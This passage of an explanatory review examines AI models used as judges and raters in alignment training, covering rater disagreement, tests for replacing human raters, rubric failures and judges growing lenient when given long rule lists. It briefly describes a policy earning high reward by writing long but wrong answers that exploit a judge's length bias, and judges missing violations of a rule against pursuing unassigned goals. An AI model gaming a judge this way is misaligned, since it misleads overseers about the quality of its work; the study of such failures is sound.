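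The amount of data may explain part of this result. The 1,761 answers received 5,475 toxicity ratings, so using all the ratings gave the models about three times as many examples as using one per answer. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers, or roughly 260, and having so few examples could by itself explain the poor result in the last row. Comparing the average rating with the first rater's rating is fairer, because both give one rating per answer. Averaging did much better, although it also hides who disagreed. This suggests that much of the benefit came from using several people's judgements rather than from preserving their differences.

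The study gives good reason not to discard every disputed item. But it measured success by lower toxicity according to an AI judge, so it can't show whether the trained models represented the different groups of raters fairly.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired and costs much less than a person. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues could label 1,000 outputs with simulated raters for $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as those raters agreed with each other.

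*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether an AI judge can replace people. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the test estimates how often the AI's labels are at least as good as those of a randomly chosen person, for example by being closer to the majority. At least one AI model passed on nine of the ten datasets tested.

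Passing the test shows that an AI judge can stand in for a typical member of the group of raters. If most of the raters like invented links, a judge that always rewards them will pass more easily than a person who opens them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can amplify biases and may do poorly on tasks that need specialist knowledge. They also describe a version of the test that gives weight to minority opinions.

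An AI judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. It might prefer accurate answers only because they tend to be longer. It would then do well on ordinary pairs, but a policy could earn high rewards by writing long answers that are wrong.

Rubrics don't fully solve these problems. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rulers*, identify three recurring failures when AI judges use them: small changes in the prompt alter how a judge applies the rubric, its reasoning lacks evidence that anyone can check, and it draws the boundaries between grades differently from people. Judges also interpret the same rules differently from one another. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested AI judges on 5,000 realistic scenarios with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's written principles for its Claude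 models. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half the scenarios. A developer that uses only one judge would not see this disagreement, even though the reward signal would depend on which judge it picked.

Having people check an AI's suggestions may not restore independent judgement. Tallam cites an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw a model's suggested labels worked no faster than those who didn't, but became more confident and chose labels closer to the model's.

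### One rule or a long list

An AI judge can also apply the same rule differently depending on what else is in its instructions. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each model judged every conversation against each rule separately, and then against all 57 together.

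In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the judges were almost always more lenient with the long list. Many of the largest changes were for style rules, such as the rule to be concise, but some were for safety rules. With the long list, all six judges were less likely to report violations of a rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the model.

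Liao and colleagues also counted how often the judge's verdict on the whole list conflicted with its verdicts on separate rules. Usually, the judge had found at least one violation when checking rules separately but none when checking the full list. The conflict rate rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Some of this increase would occur even if the judge didn't become more lenient, because more separate checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 57 checks would produce at least one in 44% of conversations. The changes in verdicts on individual rules are therefore better evidence of leniency than the conflict rate.

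A lenient verdict may be correct, because a judge given only the rule "be concise" may penalize a long answer that another rule justifies. But a rule against encouraging self-harm should apply just as strictly when it appears beside rules about tone. The study compared the judges' verdicts only with each other, so it can't show how many lenient verdicts were mistakes.

Asking the judges to assess each rule in the list before giving an overall verdict made three more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better for Gemma-4-31B, the only judge in the main training experiment, and reduced its conflict rate from 71% to 38%. The researchers rewarded it for matching its own separate verdicts, but they note that training it in the other direction would have been equally valid, so consistency alone gave them no reason to prefer the stricter reading.

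Liao and colleagues also used an AI system to rewrite the rules so that judges would interpret them more consistently. The two best versions removed the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced a new one in 4%. Both versions added priorities and exceptions, which tell a judge when one rule overrides another. These additions can change what the developer's policy requires, so the researchers advise people to check every revised set of rules before using it.
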